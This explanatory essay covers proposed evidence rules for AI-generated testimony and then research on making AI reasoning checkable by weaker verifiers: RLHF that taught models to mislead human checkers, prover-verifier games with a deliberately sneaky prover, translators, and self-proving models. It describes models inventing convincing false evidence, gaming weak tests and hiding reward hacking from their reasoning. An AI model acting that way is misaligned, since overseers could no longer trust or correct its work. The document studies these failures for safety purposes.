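The future of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for its October 15 meeting to consider, among other things, whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario, by contrast, is going ahead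 with its own rules on AI-generated evidence (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and to admit them only under the existing exceptions (summarized in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). A witness generally can't tell the jury what another person told her, because that is hearsay, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

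Furman's committee had doubted that the hearsay rule could help, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. An AI can't take an oath or face a jury, but in one way it is easier to question than any human witness. A lawyer with access to the system could give it the same patient records without the doctor's note and see whether the dose changes, whereas a human expert who was asked again would still remember what the police told him.

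### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Courts have other safeguards besides their tests to keep experts honest, and most of these are weaker for AI. A human expert has a career outside the courtroom and wants colleagues to respect him. If a judge excludes his testimony, lawyers will bring up the exclusion the next time he takes the stand. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, and its successor can behave differently. The developer has a reputation to protect, but one wrong opinion among millions would do little damage to it. Most people who receive the AI's opinions also have no opposing lawyer to look for mistakes.

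Human experts also testify under oath and can go to prison for perjury. Perjury is hard to prove when the testimony is an opinion, because a prosecutor would have to show that the expert didn't believe it. The threat still discourages experts from inventing data, because fabrication leaves evidence. A court can't imprison an AI. It can punish a lawyer who files false material, as judges have done over invented citations, but this deters the lawyer and doesn't change what the AI writes.

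The most important difference between the courtroom and a weaker checker of AI is that opposing experts have similar ability. Two toxicologists who disagree have roughly the same training, and either could find the other's mistake given the data and enough time. Cross-examination relies on this too, because the lawyer usually gets her best questions from her own expert. The trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied show that mistakes can go unchallenged when only one side has an expert. The analysts who testified in those trials were ordinary laboratory staff, and any good scientist could have spotted their mistakes.

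If an AI is far more capable than every available human, both sides are in the position of those defendants. One side could consult a second AI, but a copy of the first might well make the same mistakes. A different company's model would be a better choice if it is about as capable and has an incentive to find the truth.

Black-box studies are also less informative for AI. They work for fingerprints because researchers can make prints whose source they know, and because an examiner's skill changes slowly. Running a model on 10,000 cases with known answers would be quicker and cheaper than recruiting 169 examiners, so courts could demand much larger studies of AI than of people. But nobody knows the answers to the questions on which an AI is most useful as an expert, such as what a new drug will do in patients it hasn't been tested on.

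## Can models be trained to write explanations that weaker checkers can check?

Developers could reward an AI during training for writing explanations that are easy to check. The risk is that any reward for passing a check also rewards explanations that lead the checker to accept wrong answers.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects human checkers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs. Checkers had three minutes to check each answer,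 with access to the full text, and ten minutes to check each program.

People approved the models' work more often after training, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
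|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward depended on two easy tests because the human checkers usually wrote only two or three simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the checker's first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so people had to rely on tests instead of reading it. On the questions, it learned to invent more convincing evidence and to contradict itself less.

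This result came from very unusual training, though researchers often cited it as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, looked at the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the text at all, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded.

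Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full texts, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. When they cut the texts short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human tests or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

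Wen and colleagues showed that people accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but their experiment is weak evidence that standard RLHF produces such a model. The repeat of the experiment suggests that the outcome depends on whether the checker that gives the reward can see the evidence. If it can't, the model can improve its score only by being more persuasive.

### The prover-verifier game

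In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train directly for *legibility*, meaning how easily a weaker checker can tell whether written reasoning is correct. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They called the explainer a *prover* and the checker a *verifier*. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

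As a comparison, OpenAI researchers first trained a prover only to get right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking those from a less heavily trained prover.

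The game then adds the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to half of the problems and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains on the other half, with instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
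3. The researchers add solutions from the new provers to the verifier's training data, then start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that worked in one round should work less well in the next, because the verifier has trained on examples of it. The sneaky prover then has to find a subtler one. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The second version's arithmetic is correct, so a checker has to reread the problem to notice that "three times" has become five.

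If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can also learn to tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes. In the first round, a very small model could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. By the last round it could do little better than guess, so style no longer helped the verifier much. Under a different reward formula, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool.

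The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training was unstable and produced rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

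### The legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions under the 45-second limit. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is encouraging because text that was easier for a small model to check was also easier for people, even though no human had rated solutions during training.

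But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. The difference is called the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost by making a model's work checkable. According to OpenAI, training with the game produced about half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

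People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have grown tired or learned as they went. If it holds up, the game made honest solutions easier to check but also produced a model better at deceiving people. People might do better if they trained on sneaky solutions, as the verifier did, but the study didn't test this.

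The verifier's soundness is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers by training new provers solely to fool them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth the size of the prover. Verifiers a thousandth the size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. A longer or different attack might still work. Kirchner and colleagues also require the verifier to withstand only provers of the same kind as the helpful one, a weaker condition than full soundness.

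Grade-school mathematics is a favourable test because the problems are short, the steps are standard and a program can mark the final answers. To train models on harder subjects, developers would also need known answers, or would have to hope that habits learned on problems with known answers carry over to problems without them.

### Do more capable models write less legibly?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 publicly available models. They gave two much weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and asked them to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. Reasoning scored well if it helped the weaker models reach the right answer.

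More accurate models tended to score slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate at 81%, came eleventh of the 12. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and had the most helpful reasoning, so the abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest overstates the pattern.

In mathematics, models with more helpful reasoning were also easier to check. Phi-3-Mini, a weak model, was more likely to be right when it flagged one of their solutions as wrong. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. They suggest that the weak models lacked the scientific facts they needed. *Trust but Verify* (2026) also gives missing knowledge as the reason a model's verdicts on answers to Humanity's Last Exam were near random. Training an explainer to write clear steps won't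 help a checker that can't tell whether the facts in them are true.

Ordinary training may do little to reward legible writing. Roytburg and colleagues used three publicly available reward models to score solutions to problems that all 12 models in the study had solved. The scores were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped weaker models.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

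Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to rewrite the solution for the checker. Kim and Lee tried this by training a *solver* only for right answers, then leaving it unchanged and training a *translator* to turn its solutions into a checkable form.

The translator also plays two roles. In one, it must keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly. In the other, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

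| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator therefore kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, which isn't very surprising because it mostly had to copy the solver's final answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. It is harder to tell whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee saw that the solutions became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, but they ran no tests with people. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because the prover in that game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the prover's low score.

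The solver was still wrong on 43% of the problems. In those cases, the translator's task was to write a convincing account of a wrong answer, and the verifier was the only safeguard. Because a translator can make correct solutions checkable but can't fix incorrect ones, the verifier in a good system would reject many translations.

### If the translation isn't how the model found the answer

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's final answer. This is much weaker than requiring the translator to report what produced the answer. A solver could guess, and a translator that wrote a clean derivation of the guess would still count as faithful.

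This does no harm if the checker tests every step, but people may skip checks because a derivation is clear. For example, if the hospital's AI had copied its dose from the doctor's note, the pharmacists might accept a clear translation without measuring the clearance it assumes.

One advantage of a translator is that it leaves the solver's own chain of thought unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look legible might teach a model to hide its intentions. Google's small experiment with Gemini gives some support to that worry, since such training reduced admissions of reward hacking. Developers can give the translation to the pharmacists to check, and keep the original reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if they also avoid training the solver on how its original reasoning looks.

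### A verifier that can't be fooled

All the verifiers so far were neural networks that learned from examples, so each had errors a prover could find. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead train a model to convince a fixed verification algorithm, and call the result a *self-proving model*. The algorithm can ask questions over several rounds, as in sum-check, and a mathematical theorem guarantees its soundness for every input.

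Amit and colleagues tested the idea with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model gives 6 as the answer for 84 and 30. It can prove this simply by adding the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model's answer is 12, the verifier rejects it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If the answer is 3, the model can't supply a valid equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

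The model learns only completeness, which is the ability to prove right answers. It may still fail to prove some of them, and its success rate is an average over typical inputs, so it may do badly on unusual ones. Soundness comes from the verification algorithm, so more training can't teach the model to get false answers accepted unless the program has bugs. If the verifier is learned, the same training can also teach the model to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

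Lean's kernel plays a similar role when developers train a model to write formal proofs. In both cases, someone first has to state the question precisely.

### Learning which questions to ask

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) consider tasks for which nobody can write the verifier by hand. In a *neural interactive proof*, the prover and the verifier are both neural networks, and the verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover and when to accept its answer.

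In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines had the same structure. A good strategy is to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to do well, including some too weak to solve the problem alone. Accuracy didn't improve when the prover could send only one message and the verifier couldn't reply, because the strategy requires the verifier to ask a question.

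A second experiment used programs, half of which contained a small bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The best procedures raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. However, a change in the training method also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so some of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure against a deceptive prover, which can keep using whatever kind of bug the verifier misses. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a verifier trained for its worst case, against a prover that responds as well as it can, would in theory satisfy the definition of an interactive proof. Finding that solution is difficult in practice, and their experiments used simpler training. To estimate the worst case, they tested the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs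 it got wrong every time. Most of the procedures reduced this number. Even a count of zero would apply only to the programs they tested and the provers they trained.

They warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and warn that it involves training a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one. A developer who uses such a game has to keep the sneaky model from being released or reused, because it may also be able to mislead people. Zhang and colleagues would count a learned verifier's approval as evidence only with a bound on the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. None of the learned verifiers in these experiments has such a bound.
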